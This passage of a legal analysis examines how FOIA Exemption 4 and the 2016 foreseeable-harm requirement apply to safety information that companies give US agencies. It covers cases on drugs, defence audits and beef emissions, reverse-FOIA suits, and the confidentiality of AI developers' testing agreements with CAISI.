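A company's own test results for a product it sells are the easiest safety information to classify as commercial, because they describe the product. It makes no difference whether they are favourable. Results for a product still in development should usually qualify too. The lens makers submitted their data to get permission to sell, and the Ninth Circuit accepts that commercial information can concern future transactions.

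Research without a commercial purpose is less likely to qualify as commercial information. In 1974, the D.C. Circuit held that scientists' research designs in applications for government grants were not commercial, even though the scientists competed for jobs and recognition. By contrast, a Washington court found in 2007 that a professor had a commercial interest in his research because he had applied for patents and formed a company. If a university laboratory volunteered a new method for testing machinery, the method might therefore not be commercial. Its results from testing a manufacturer's machine could still be commercial because they would describe the manufacturer's product.

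Incident narratives usually contain several kinds of information. An account of how a chemical reactor overheated describes how the company makes what it sells, so it should qualify as commercial under either circuit's test. The same narrative might explain how managers disciplined the operator or why training had been poor, which is closer to the Volkswagen material. A passage is not commercial merely because it embarrasses the company. Each passage must also have been obtained from a person, which covers what the company's engineers told a government investigator but not the investigator's own opinion of their decisions.

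Near-miss reports raise the most doubt about the word "commercial". The test does not depend on harm, so a report can qualify even if no accident occurred. The D.C. Circuit treated INPO's reminders about minor operating and maintenance difficulties as commercial, along with its reports on serious events. A report that a valve almost failed would probably qualify, since it describes the equipment that produces the company's goods. A report that a tired technician almost fell from a ladder describes a workplace hazard that could arise in any business. The company could argue that tired technicians reduce its output, but that connection is about as indirect as the one between Allied Universal's headcount and its sales.

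Companies may have the weakest claim to secrecy for reports about their workers' ordinary mistakes. In the INPO litigation, the argument that publicity would make people less candid was mainly about workers who had to describe such mistakes. But a worker's candour does not make a report commercial, so a company that wants to protect the report has to show how the mistake relates to the product or service it sells.

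## The separate requirement that disclosure would cause foreseeable harm

Under a 2016 amendment to FOIA, an agency that proves a record falls within Exemption 4 must also satisfy the foreseeable-harm requirement before it can withhold the record. The amendment applies to requests made after 30 June 2016. It could matter a great deal to companies that share safety data, because Buckley's 1992 rule did not require agencies to prove that publishing volunteered information would do harm. The amendment's effect depends on what counts as harm, which judges disagree about.

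### The 2016 amendment

Under 5 U.S.C. 552(a)(8)(A), an agency shall "withhold information under this section only if" at least one of these conditions holds:

- "the agency reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest protected by an exemption"
- "disclosure is prohibited by law"

The agency must also consider releasing part of a record when it cannot release the whole, and take reasonable steps to separate out the non-exempt parts. Under subparagraph (B), the paragraph does not require an agency to disclose information that Exemption 3 covers or that the law otherwise prohibits it from disclosing.

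Congress passed the amendment because it believed agencies were overusing exemptions that allow but do not require secrecy. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Foreseeable Harm Standard*, Congress was most concerned about Exemption 5 and the privilege for internal deliberations. The House committee wanted agencies to identify the harm and link it to specific information in the record. The Senate committee ruled out "speculative or abstract fears" and fear of embarrassment as reasons to withhold information.

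The two conditions come almost word for word from a March 2009 memorandum in which Attorney General Eric Holder told agencies when the Justice Department would defend their refusals in court. A later attorney general could have withdrawn the memorandum, but now that the conditions are in the statute, only Congress can repeal them.

The request in *Argus Leader* was older than the amendment, so the Supreme Court did not mention the new requirement. Varadarajan notes that a group of FOIA scholars had told the Court that, for this reason, its ruling could affect only nine cases. They were wrong, because courts have since applied the Court's definition of "confidential" to newer requests too. But those requests also come under the 2016 law, and requesters soon argued that the law had restored some of the protection the Court had just taken away from them.

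The Justice Department's October 2019 guidance on Exemption 4 did not address the foreseeable harm requirement. In 2022, Attorney General Merrick Garland told agencies to discuss it in their final letters to requesters.

### Whether losing secrecy is itself the harm

The wording of some exemptions includes a harm test. For example, one part of Exemption 7 covers law-enforcement records whose release could help people break the law. Several Washington trial judges have held that an agency that proves this risk has also satisfied the 2016 requirement. Agencies could have made a similar argument about Exemption 4 until 2019, when the Supreme Court rejected the National Parks harm test.

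Alternatively, the government argued that disclosure harms a protected interest simply by ending the information's secrecy. In *American Small Business League v. Department of Defense* (2019), Judge Alsup of the federal trial court in San Francisco agreed. The League, a non-profit group, wanted about 2,000 pages on how Lockheed Martin and other defence contractors used small businesses as subcontractors. The companies had submitted most of the material under a voluntary programme that let each one file a single annual plan covering all its contracts.

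Alsup had already scheduled a trial on whether disclosure would cause the companies substantial competitive harm when the Supreme Court rejected that test. The companies and the government then asked him to rule without a trial. The League argued that the 2016 law had in effect restored the old test, and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2019) filed a brief in the case. Alsup refused to use the 2016 law to get around the Supreme Court's decision. He held that Exemption 4 protects the private nature of information and that disclosure would destroy it "no matter the circumstance".

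Alsup was uneasy that the companies apparently needed only to recite the "magic words" that they customarily and actually kept the information confidential. In his experience, companies often made that claim about "standard fare blather". He did order the government to release its own ratings and assessments, because those had not come from the companies.

Under his reading, an agency would satisfy the 2016 law's harm requirement every time it proved that the information was confidential, because Exemption 4 applies only to information that is still private, and releasing private information always ends its privacy.

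Five weeks later, Chief Judge Howell in Washington took a different view in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2019). The case concerned contract proposals for the border wall, according to the Department of Justice's *Ctr. for Investigative Reporting v. Customs & Border Prot* (2019). Howell required the agency to explain how disclosing the specific information would harm a protected interest. Her example was "genuine harm" to the submitter's economic or business interests that would dissuade others from submitting similar information. She wrote that the 2016 requirement replaced the competitive-harm test "to some extent". The agency had not shown that Exemption 4 covered the withheld information at all, so it also failed the harm requirement.

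*Foreseeable Harm* (Pollack and Singh, 2023) points out that "genuine harm" comes from Justice Breyer's partial dissent in *Argus Leader*. Howell, a trial judge, took the test from an opinion that did not win a majority, but the majority had rejected harm only as part of the meaning of "confidential", and Howell was applying a separate provision that expressly refers to harm.

Another judge in Alsup's court took Howell's approach the same year, in a case about federal contractors' workforce data. The judge held that the agency had to show harm even if the companies had kept the data private and the government had promised secrecy. Other judges avoided the question. In the 2021 case about complaints over Juul e-cigarettes, the New York court described the split but declined to take a side "just yet".

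### The muscular dystrophy drug

The Second Circuit was the first appeals court to address the dispute. The case concerned Exondys 51, Sarepta Therapeutics' drug for some patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease that affects boys and young men. Sarepta's application to the FDA included reports on two studies of the same twelve patients. Reviewers in five parts of the agency unanimously recommended rejection because of deficiencies in the studies. Janet Woodcock, who headed the FDA's drug centre, overrode them. The commissioner upheld her decision, and the FDA approved the drug in September 2016.

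Charles Seife, a science writer and journalism professor, requested the records that December. The FDA released about 45,000 pages but redacted parts of the study reports and their appendices. On appeal, Seife did not dispute that Exemption 4 covered the redacted passages, so the court had to decide whether releasing them would cause the kind of harm the 2016 law requires for withholding.

In *Seife v. FDA, et al* (2022), Judge Chin read Exemption 4 as a whole. It protects confidential information only if the information is commercial or financial and the agency obtained it from a person, so he concluded that the relevant harm is harm to the submitter's commercial or financial interests. He rejected Alsup's reading, under which losing confidentiality is enough, because Congress had written the 2016 law for cases in which an exemption applies but disclosure would do no harm. Under Alsup's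 reading, Exemption 4 would have no such cases. Congress had also explicitly excluded Exemption 3 from the requirement, but not Exemption 4.

The government and Sarepta relied on *Argus Leader*, but Chin answered that the Supreme Court had interpreted a single word in that case and had not considered which interests the whole exemption protects. Chin also rejected Seife's proposal to make the agency show a measurable fall in the information's economic value, because the statute contains no such limit.

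Sarepta's main witness was its chief of staff, Ian Estepan, who had a background in healthcare investing but was not a scientist or a doctor. He swore that competitors could use the information to take shortcuts in their research, design studies of similar drugs, run trials comparing their drugs with Sarepta's, or predict the company's next moves. Seife's best-qualified witness on this point, former FDA official Peter Lurie, thought the study results had "small incremental value to competitors". This helped Sarepta, because Chin required some commercial harm but not much. Seife also argued that very similar information was already public, but he did not specify what had been public when he made his request, and the FDA won.

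Chin reasoned that anything that benefited Sarepta's competitors would "necessarily" harm Sarepta. This is doubtful as a general rule, because a rival can learn something from an old study without taking any sales from the company that ran it. If other courts adopt the reasoning, agencies will seldom have trouble meeting the requirement for information from companies in competitive industries. Chin called the FDA's internal dispute over the drug "concerning", but he held that FOIA has no exception for cases where disclosure might serve public health.

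The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Second Circuit Holds FOIA Exemption 4 Still Requires Showing of "Competitive Harm"* (2022), read the ruling as requiring competitive harm, though not substantial competitive harm. Chin's phrase, "commercial or financial harm", is broader. A company that loses customers because the public learns of a fault in its product suffers a commercial loss even if no competitor copies anything. Chin did not have to decide whether such a loss would be enough.

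Two sources suggest, without settling the matter, that harm from public scrutiny should not count. Judge Pillard wrote in *CREW*, the 2023 case about execution drugs, that Exemption 4 does not protect against "any and all commercial harm", including harm from public scrutiny, but she was deciding whether companies' names were commercial information. The Senate committee refused to count embarrassment, but it was probably thinking mainly of embarrassed officials.

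### How specific the agency has to be

The D.C. Circuit has developed its standard for proving foreseeable harm mainly in cases about the government's internal deliberations. In *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2021), it required the agency to explain concretely how disclosure "would", not "could", damage those deliberations. The explanation has to fit the type of material and the context, so one general statement about every withheld record is not enough. A Washington trial judge held in 2018 that an agency may group similar records if it explains the harm for each group.

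In *Leopold v. Department of Justice* (2024), the D.C. Circuit applied the requirement to bank-supervision records under Exemption 8 and called it an "independent and meaningful burden". The next year, according to the Department of Justice's *Rudometkin v. United States* (2025), the court accepted some government statements that it thought resembled boilerplate it had rejected before, because the harm from releasing the documents concerned was "manifest". When Freedom Watch sought FDA records about the drug Levaquin, a trial court refused to approve the agency's withholdings because the government had presented no evidence of foreseeable harm, according to the opinion on LAW.co.

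These rulings do not identify the interests that Exemption 4 protects. The D.C. Circuit could have addressed that question in the 2023 Boeing 737 MAX case, because the passengers' group made its request after the amendment took effect. As Varadarajan notes, the opinion does not mention the foreseeable-harm requirement. It is therefore equally weak evidence that Boeing's documents met the requirement or that the court thought it did not apply.

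The requirement changed the result for some records in the Tennessee Valley Authority case of May 2026. Judge Larsen of the Sixth Circuit examined the harm from disclosing each category of records that the law firm McGuireWoods had supplied. She accepted that publishing the firm's legal updates would make it harder to attract paying clients, and that its client lists would help competing firms. But the TVA had also withheld emails about scheduling meetings, naming one of the industry groups, and using the document-sharing platform eRoom. Larsen thought these might be superficially commercial, since law firms are paid to organise such things. The TVA's witness had called eRoom proprietary but had not explained how disclosing an email about using it could hurt the firm. Larsen held that the TVA should not have withheld the substance of these emails under Exemption 4.

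Larsen was less demanding about the TVA's insurance policy. The policy had expired, and the insurer, AEGIS, did not appear to have any significant competitor. She still found foreseeable harm because the terms would indirectly reveal how AEGIS assessed risk, which would make it cheaper for another insurer to enter the market. A submitter can therefore meet the requirement by pointing to a future competitor.

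In August 2026, Judge Amit Mehta of the Washington trial court applied the D.C. Circuit's general standard to Exemption 4 in the Tyson Foods case (opinion available on LAW.co). Tyson said that producing its Brazen Beef emitted at least 10% less greenhouse gas than producing conventional beef. The Environmental Working Group, which challenged that claim, wanted two documents: Tyson's method of accounting for emissions and a table of emission sources.

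Mehta first held that both documents were trade secrets because they described how Tyson produced the beef. He contrasted them with data collected after production about a product's safety or effectiveness, so this part of the ruling offers little help to a company with ordinary safety data. He also found the documents commercial and confidential before considering whether disclosure would cause foreseeable harm.

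Chad Martin, a senior vice president at Tyson, swore that competitors could use the documents to work out the company's production process and offer a similar product without paying for the research. The requester objected that Martin had not distinguished the harm that each document would cause. Mehta answered that even if this criticism had been fair at first, Martin's second sworn statement had dealt with it. An agency can therefore strengthen a weak explanation after the requester sues, if the submitter is willing to help.

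The requester had brought a separate consumer-protection suit against Tyson. In the settlement, Tyson agreed that for five years it would not make certain climate claims about its beef unless experts substantiated them. Mehta held a hearing in July 2026 on whether the settlement removed the risk of harm, and decided that it did not. The agency had to foresee harm when it made its decision, so a later event it could not have anticipated did not undermine its judgement. Tyson had also not given up on climate-friendly beef, so competitors could still profit from its research.

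### Whether the Trade Secrets Act makes the question unnecessary

If disclosure is "prohibited by law", an agency can withhold an exempt record without foreseeing harm. If the Trade Secrets Act prohibits disclosing every record that Exemption 4 covers, an agency could withhold any of those records without considering harm.

The Cause of Action Institute's *Recent FOIA Exemption 4 Decision Highlights Problems with SCOTUS's Holding*, written shortly after Alsup's ruling, noted that several agencies already regarded disclosure of Exemption 4 material as prohibited by law. Courts had not yet considered this argument, but the Institute, which had filed a brief in *Argus Leader*, thought it could be decisive.

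Submitters can find support in the wording of subparagraph (B), which mentions information covered by Exemption 3 and, separately, information that the law prohibits agencies from disclosing. Since Exemption 3 already covers many secrecy statutes, the separate phrase presumably refers to something else, and the Trade Secrets Act is an obvious candidate. Congress was also worried about exemptions that leave agencies free to disclose, and an official who risks prosecution for releasing a company's records does not have that freedom.

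The argument is circular because each side has to assume how one statute applies in order to apply the other. The Trade Secrets Act forbids disclosure only when no other law authorises it. If releasing a record would do no harm, a requester can say that FOIA requires its release and so authorises it. The agency can reply that FOIA does not require release because the Trade Secrets Act prohibits it.

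The structure of the 2016 law favours the requester. As Chin noted, Congress excluded Exemption 3 from the harm requirement but left Exemption 4 subject to it. That choice would be strange if the Trade Secrets Act, an older criminal statute, already removed every Exemption 4 record from the requirement. The better reading is that the Trade Secrets Act applies after a record meets FOIA's own conditions for withholding, including harm.

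No appeals court has adopted that reading, however. The trial judge in *Seife* found that disclosure would either cause foreseeable harm or break the law. Chin upheld the result on the first ground and left the second undecided. In the TVA case, Larsen quoted both conditions, then ruled against the agency on the scheduling emails because it had not explained what harm disclosure would cause. Her ruling is hard to reconcile with the idea that the law always prohibits disclosure of exempt information, but she did not discuss the Trade Secrets Act in her analysis of Exemption 4. If a court accepts the agencies' view, they will not have to show foreseeable harm in these cases.

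### Whether lost cooperation counts

The safety information a company volunteers may be of no use to its competitors. The company's best argument for secrecy may then be that disclosure would lead it, or others like it, to stop sharing such information. That harm would fall mainly on the government, and courts differ on whether it counts as foreseeable harm under the statute.

Chin reasoned that the phrase "obtained from a person" indicates harm to that person, and he defined the protected interests as the submitter's own. Under his test, a prediction that companies would stop volunteering information is therefore probably not enough in New York unless disclosure would also cause the submitter some commercial or financial harm.

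Howell connected the two kinds of harm with an example in which disclosure damages a company's business and so discourages others from submitting similar information. She introduced the example with "such as", so an agency could argue that lost cooperation is enough by itself, but she did not decide that.

Larsen went further in principle. Quoting *Argus Leader*, she wrote that the interests Exemption 4 protects include assuring private parties that the government will treat their information properly, so that they will cooperate with federal programmes. But she looked only for commercial harm. She found that releasing the scheduling emails would cause none, and did not ask whether it might make law firms less willing to deal with the TVA. Mehta declined to consider Tyson's claim that disclosure would discourage companies from sharing information with the Department of Agriculture, because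 the competitive harm was enough. He had treated Tyson's submission as voluntary, so the claim was at least plausible.

The Supreme Court's statement about cooperation is good authority for counting this harm, and in *Critical Mass* the D.C. Circuit treated the continued availability of volunteered information as an interest that Exemption 4 protects. Judge Pillard's remark in *CREW* that the exemption's text does not mention the government's interests weighs against counting it. But she was interpreting the word "commercial", whereas the test under the 2016 law is whether disclosure would harm an interest that the exemption protects.

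If lost cooperation does count as harm, courts should require evidence of it. If judges applied Buckley's 1992 presumption to the 2016 law, every volunteered record would meet the foreseeable-harm requirement, and the requirement would have no more effect than it did under Alsup's reading. The D.C. Circuit's 2021 standard seems to rule this out, because the court rejected a general claim that disclosure would discourage the free exchange of information.

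The defence contractors' case included better evidence. Nancy Deskins, a former Lockheed employee, swore that the company at first gave the Defense Department information "only at a very high level" because it worried about confidentiality. She said it provided more detail after officials promised to protect the material, and that its continued participation depended on those promises. Alsup used her statement to decide whether the government had given an assurance of privacy. The statement would also have helped to show a risk of lost cooperation, because it showed how the company behaved before and after the promise.

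The nuclear safety reports would be a closer case. The NRC could rely on the threat in the INPO chief executive's letter, which was more specific than a general prediction. Under Chin's test, the NRC would also have to show commercial harm to INPO, which is a non-profit, or perhaps to its member utilities. The utilities' most obvious commercial risk was bad publicity about their plants.

### How much the requirement narrows Exemption 4

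Varadarajan thinks the harm requirement could limit Exemption 4 even more than *CREW*'s stricter definition of "commercial" does. She argues that the two together could reduce the effect of *Argus Leader* without new legislation. That matters to requesters because a 2019 Senate bill to restore the substantial-competitive-harm test did not pass.

Gorsuch refused to add a harm requirement to Exemption 4 because its text contained none, but the text of the 2016 amendment does contain one. Submitters are therefore unpersuasive when they reply that the Supreme Court found no competitive-harm test in Exemption 4 and that judges should not restore it under another name. Congress's later failure to pass a bill restoring the test, which submitters could also cite, is poor evidence of what Congress had meant three years earlier. The bill would also have demanded substantial harm, which Chin did not.

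Submitters have a better argument about predictability. A harm requirement brings back some of the uncertainty that companies faced under the National Parks test, especially while courts disagree about what the requirement means.

The results so far should reassure companies that can describe a competitive risk. Sarepta and Tyson both kept their information secret with sworn statements from executives, and neither court asked how large the loss would be. In the TVA case, only routine emails failed the harm requirement. Howell ruled against the customs agency partly because it had not shown that Exemption 4 applied. Varadarajan's reading of the law is sound, but these cases suggest that agencies mainly fail the requirement when they explain too little or withhold records that contain nothing sensitive.

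The foreseeable-harm requirement could have more effect on safety records that are damaging but useless to competitors, such as an account of how an operator ignored an alarm. A company would probably have to argue that publication would hurt its reputation or discourage companies from sharing such accounts. Both arguments came up in Tyson's case, and Mehta left both undecided.

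## What a submitter can do when its information is requested, and what Exemption 4 does not stop

In most of the cases so far, the agency and the company both wanted secrecy. But an agency may decide that Exemption 4 does not cover a record and prepare to release it. To keep the record secret, the company then has to challenge the agency's decision, with little time and under a standard of review that favours the agency.

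### Marking and notice

In June 1987, President Reagan issued Executive Order 12,600, which required agencies to set up procedures for notifying companies before releasing their information. Business groups had been seeking the same protection through an amendment to FOIA, but that effort had faded by the end of 1986, according to the Department of Justice's *Executive Order on Business Data Issued* (1987). The order's last section gives companies no right to enforce it in court, according to the text on the Reagan Library's website (1987). Each agency's regulations contain the detailed rules.

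The Commerce Department's rule matters for AI developers because the department runs the federal centre that tests their models. *Confidential commercial information*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), encourages a company to mark the parts of a submission it considers exempt, when it sends them or within a reasonable time afterwards. The State Department's parallel rule, also in the eCFR, requires marking at the time of submission. Under both rules, the markings expire after ten years unless the company justifies a longer period.

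Marking information as confidential normally obliges the agency to contact the company before releasing it, though the marking does not make the information exempt. Without a marking, the company depends on an official noticing that the material might be confidential. Marking every page is also risky, because the Commerce Department may release information without inviting the company to object if the marking is "obviously frivolous".

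Commerce must send the company a written notice that describes the requested information or encloses copies, unless it has already decided to withhold the information, the information is lawfully public, or another statute requires disclosure. A company may therefore never hear about a request that Commerce refuses, but if the requester sues, Commerce must promptly tell the company.

Once the notice arrives, the company has seven working days to object, or ten if it asks for more time and a FOIA officer agrees. If it misses the deadline, Commerce assumes it has no objection. That is little time to review a long technical report whose authors may have left the company, so a careful submitter will collect the evidence for an objection when it sends the report.

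### What a useful objection contains

Commerce requires the company to identify each portion it wants withheld and explain why Exemption 4 covers it. The 1987 order still refers to "substantial competitive harm", but since 2019 the Department of Justice has told agencies to use the notice process to ask how the company treats the information and whether the government promised to keep it secret. A company should also address foreseeable harm, since the agency normally cannot withhold the record unless it foresees harm from disclosure.

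Suppose a lift manufacturer has volunteered its brake test results and wants to object to their release. A useful objection would identify the stopping distances on pages 12 to 15 and include a sworn statement from the head of testing. The statement could explain that only eleven engineers can open the file, that an outside laboratory signed a confidentiality agreement, and that a competitor could use the figures to choose a brake lining without running its own tests. The company could also enclose the agency's written assurance of confidentiality and a copy of the report with only those figures blacked out. If it replied only that the whole report is "proprietary and highly sensitive", the agency would have almost no basis for withholding it.

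The objection may itself be subject to FOIA, so the company should describe its secrets without revealing them. It should also raise every argument at this stage, because a judge will usually consider only the record the agency had when it decided. According to *Reverse FOIA*, a chapter of the Department of Justice's guide to the Act, a Missouri court refused in 1998 to read sworn statements that a company had not given the agency. A company that sues the agency usually can't improve its evidence afterward. Tyson could do so after the requester sued, but in that case the agency was arguing to keep the information secret.

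If Commerce rejects the objection, it must send the company its reasons and a description of what it will release. It must wait seven working days after the company receives this notice before releasing it, or ten if it has granted an extension. The company has to go to court in that time, because a judge can't stop a release that has already happened.

### *Chrysler* and the right to sue

A submitter's lawsuit to stop a release is called a reverse-FOIA suit. The legal basis for these suits comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979). As a federal contractor, Chrysler had to file reports on its affirmative action programmes and the make-up of its workforce. When outsiders requested some of this material, the Defense Logistics Agency decided to release it, and Chrysler sued.

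The Court unanimously held that FOIA is "exclusively a disclosure statute". Its exemptions let an agency withhold information but do not give the submitter a right to secrecy. Chrysler could not sue under the Trade Secrets Act either, because the Court found no sign that Congress wanted companies to enforce that criminal statute themselves.

Chrysler could, however, sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows courts to set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary or contrary to law. A decision to release information in violation of the Trade Secrets Act is contrary to law, so a court can set it aside.

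The Trade Secrets Act allows disclosures that the law authorises, and the government argued that the Labor Department's own regulations authorised the release of Chrysler's reports. The Court disagreed, because a regulation can supply that authority only if Congress has delegated the power to make it and the agency has followed the required procedure. Congress was not concerned with publishing business secrets when it passed the statutes behind these regulations, and the department issued the regulations without inviting public comment. The Court did not decide whether the Act covered Chrysler's reports, and sent that question back to the appeals court.

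The D.C. Circuit held in 1987 that the Trade Secrets Act covers at least everything that Exemption 4 covers. Under that ruling, an agency in Washington must withhold exempt business information unless another law authorises its release. But the Department of Justice's guide notes that the Supreme Court's 2019 decision widened Exemption 4, which may now cover information that the Act does not. The D.C. Circuit had already raised a similar doubt in 1995 because of its own ruling in *Critical Mass*.

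This doubt matters to companies that volunteer information because, if Exemption 4 is now wider than the Trade Secrets Act, an agency could choose to release some exempt information and the submitter would have no obvious statute to rely on. The gap may be small, since the Act's wording extends to a company's "processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus", which describes much safety data. Still, a company in a reverse-FOIA suit would be wise to argue separately that the Act and Exemption 4 each cover its information.

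Several other rules limit these suits. The company must prove that the information deserves protection, whereas the agency must prove this when a requester sues. The company generally has to wait for a final decision to release the record, and its case ends if the requester withdraws the request. A suit may come too late if the requester has already won. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit held that Synopsys could not win a reverse-FOIA claim over its workforce report because the trial court had already found in the requester's case that Exemption 4 did not cover the report. A company that learns of a requester's lawsuit should therefore consider joining it.

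### The helicopter and engine audits

In 2004, United Technologies owned Sikorsky, which makes helicopters, and Pratt & Whitney, which makes aircraft engines. The Defense Contract Management Agency kept staff at both companies' plants to check the quality of their work. When the staff found a problem, they could issue a report or a formal request to correct it. In March 2004, a television reporter in New Haven asked for the previous year's correction requests for the Black Hawk helicopter. In December, a Hartford newspaper reporter asked for an audit of a Pratt engine plant and related documents.

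The agency first refused the television reporter, saying disclosure would reduce the quality of the information it got from contractors. It reversed itself on appeal, and also decided to release the Pratt documents after redacting some provisions of the company's quality system. Both companies objected that competitors could learn from the documents, and Pratt supplied sworn statements and its own redacted copies. The agency replied that the companies mainly feared embarrassment. The companies sued and lost in the trial court in 2008.

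In *United Technologies Corp. v. United States Department of Defense* (2010), the companies argued that rivals would show the documents to foreign customers, who were unfamiliar with the Pentagon's exacting inspections and would overreact. Judge Henderson, writing for the D.C. Circuit, agreed with the agency on this point and held that Exemption 4 does not protect a company from bad publicity or damage to its reputation.

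The companies' other argument succeeded. Even after the redactions, the documents appeared to identify particular parts and equipment and to describe when and how the companies inspected their work. Pratt's director of quality for military engines had sworn that a competitor might use such details to improve its own manufacturing, and the agency had answered only that it had removed the sensitive material. "A naked conclusion", Henderson wrote, "is not enough." She sent the matter back for the agency to explain its decision, if it could, rather than forbidding the release.

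Courts generally defer to an agency's prediction about the effects of disclosure, and one Washington judge wrote in 2002 that the prediction need only be as plausible as the company's. But the agency must still respond to the specific evidence before it. The two companies won because they had identified technical details in their letters and sworn statements before the agency decided. Some companies have won more than reconsideration by the agency. In 1992, a Washington judge held that NASA had acted arbitrarily when it dismissed McDonnell Douglas's evidence as insufficient or not credible without offering any of its own.

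Henderson also doubted that a company could argue that disclosure would reduce the government's supply of information when the agency was willing to take that risk. She left the point open, but earlier decisions gave such arguments little chance, and a Virginia judge had called it "nonsense" to block a release on those grounds. Lost cooperation may be the best argument for secrecy available to companies that volunteer information, but it will probably help them only while the agency agrees with it.

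Henderson was applying the National Parks test, which ended in 2019. Agencies must still give the reasoned explanation she demanded, because that requirement comes from the Administrative Procedure Act. Her statement about embarrassment may also matter in disputes over foreseeable harm, although she was interpreting the old test when she made it. The Defense Department conceded that evaluations by its own inspectors contained information "obtained from a person", but an agency today might contest that point.

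### Other ways the information can get out or be used

Exemption 4 only gives an agency a reason to refuse a FOIA request. It leaves several other routes open:

| Route | Legal basis |
|---|---|
| Request from Congress | FOIA, at 5 U.S.C. 552(d), gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress |
| Court discovery | Federal discovery rules and, in criminal cases, prosecutors' duties to disclose evidence |
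| Sharing between agencies | The agencies' own statutes, within the limits of the Trade Secrets Act; FOIA's exemptions do not apply |
| Enforcement action | The statute or contract that the agency enforces |
| Leak | None, and the leak may be a crime under the Trade Secrets Act |
| Company's own public statements | None needed, because published information is no longer private |

Committees have the clearest claim to information that Congress requests, and FOIA does not stop them from publishing what they receive. Individual members' claim has been less certain. In 1980, the Federal Trade Commission asked whether it could keep refusing exempt records to members who were not acting for a committee, and the Department of Justice (1980) replied with a legal opinion.

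In a lawsuit, the other side can seek a document from the company itself. Exemption 4 doesn't prevent this because it covers only the agency's response to a FOIA request. A judge may limit who sees the document, but such an order doesn't automatically protect the agency's copy. The Tenth Circuit held in 1990 that a state court's protective order did not make documents "privileged" under Exemption 4. Companies have also claimed a privilege for candid criticism of their own work, with mixed results. Kansas Gas & Electric made this claim in a reverse-FOIA suit against the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but a Washington judge ruled in 1993 that it could not reargue a claim it had already lost in state court.

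When one agency passes information to another, the second may also receive FOIA requests for it. Commerce's notice rule covers information that the department obtains "directly or indirectly", so the original company should still be notified. But a company should read any sharing clause closely. In 2021, a Washington judge held that the Department of Agriculture had disclaimed confidentiality by telling borrowers that it might give their information to other agencies and to outsiders, including the media. A clause limited to other agencies should weaken a confidentiality claim less, because a company can share information in confidence with a limited group.

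Exemption 4 does not protect a company from liability. If a volunteered report reveals a violation, the agency can keep the report secret and still investigate, demand repairs or seek a penalty. Boeing kept its 737 MAX documents confidential but still had to reach an agreement with prosecutors. A company that wants protection from enforcement needs a separate statute or binding agreement that provides it.

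Leaks are harder to remedy because the company has little recourse once the record is out, although the government can prosecute an official who violates the Trade Secrets Act. A court may still be able to limit the damage. In 1993, an Oregon judge temporarily barred a requester from disclosing a secret chemical formula that an agency had released by mistake.

A company can also lose protection through its own statements or permissions. In a 2002 case about the blueprints of a 1935 aircraft, the Tenth Circuit reasoned that documents stop being secret once their owner allows the government to lend or release them to the public. The blueprints stayed secret only because the owner had later withdrawn its permission and the requester had not challenged the withdrawal. General statements are less likely to forfeit protection, as Boeing's promise to be an "open book" showed.

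### Why a promise is not enough

A promise of confidentiality may make an agency less willing to release a record voluntarily, but the promise alone does not exempt the record from FOIA. The requester never agreed to the promise and is entitled to any record that no exemption covers. Otherwise, an agency and a company could create a new exemption by agreeing to keep a record confidential.

The promise also affects only part of the test. It can't make a record commercial, turn the agency's own findings into information "obtained from a person", or make figures confidential again once the company has published them.

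In a 2021 case in Washington, a bank had given sensitive information to an independent monitor under an agreement that the monitor's reports "shall remain non-public". The judge accepted this as an express assurance, but also found that the reports were commercial and that disclosure would cause foreseeable harm. Without those two findings, the agency could not have withheld the reports under Exemption 4, despite its promise.

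## What AI developers give US agencies voluntarily, and the first lawsuit over those records

Congress has not required AI developers to let the government examine their models before release, so federal agencies depend on agreements. By late 2026 companies had three main ways to cooperate: testing agreements with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a framework for reviewing models before release, and a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities called GOLD EAGLE. The public knows little about the terms of any of them. In September 2026 a non-profit group sued four federal bodies to learn more about the framework and the clearinghouse.

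### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. Under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute, it signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing the models' risks. CAISI now also has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

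Companies can provide much more than account access. In 2025, Anthropic gave CAISI's testers prototypes of the filters that screen conversations with its models for dangerous content. The same year, the testers found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Such work leaves an agency with the company's documents, test results from the agency's staff, and correspondence about repairs.

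CAISI has published some of its findings. In June 2026, administration officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*. During such a pause, a FOIA request is one of the few ways an outsider can try to get a review. The pause may help companies later, because a long practice of not publishing reviews would support a claim that CAISI had implicitly promised secrecy.

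### Whether the research-agreement statute applies

A statute on cooperative research, 15 U.S.C. 3710a, might protect some of this material better than Exemption 4 does. It allows federal laboratories, including NIST, to sign cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) with companies. Under a CRADA, the company contributes money or other resources to specified research, and the laboratory contributes staff, equipment or other resources, but no money.

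One of the statute's two secrecy rules forbids the government to disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtained from the company during the work. The rule uses Exemption 4's definition, so it protects no additional information, but it requires the agency to withhold what Exemption 4 only permits it to withhold. The agency could therefore argue that the law prohibits disclosure, and that it can withhold the information without foreseeing any harm from its release.

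The other rule is more useful to a company. It lets the laboratory exempt the results of the research from FOIA for up to five years, if they would have been confidential commercial information had the company supplied them. This could cover results generated by CAISI's own staff, which Exemption 4 may not protect because the government did not obtain them from a person outside it.

CAISI's agreements are probably not CRADAs. NIST announced the first two as memoranda of understanding. Earlier in 2024 it had used a CRADA for the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a research group with more than 200 members, so the different label was probably deliberate. But the statute defines a CRADA by what each side contributes rather than by its title. An agreement under which NIST supplies testers and a company supplies models could arguably qualify, at least for joint research on test methods, though the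 argument is weaker for a routine check of a finished model. A company that wants the five-year protection would do better to ask for an agreement that cites the statute.

### The pre-release framework

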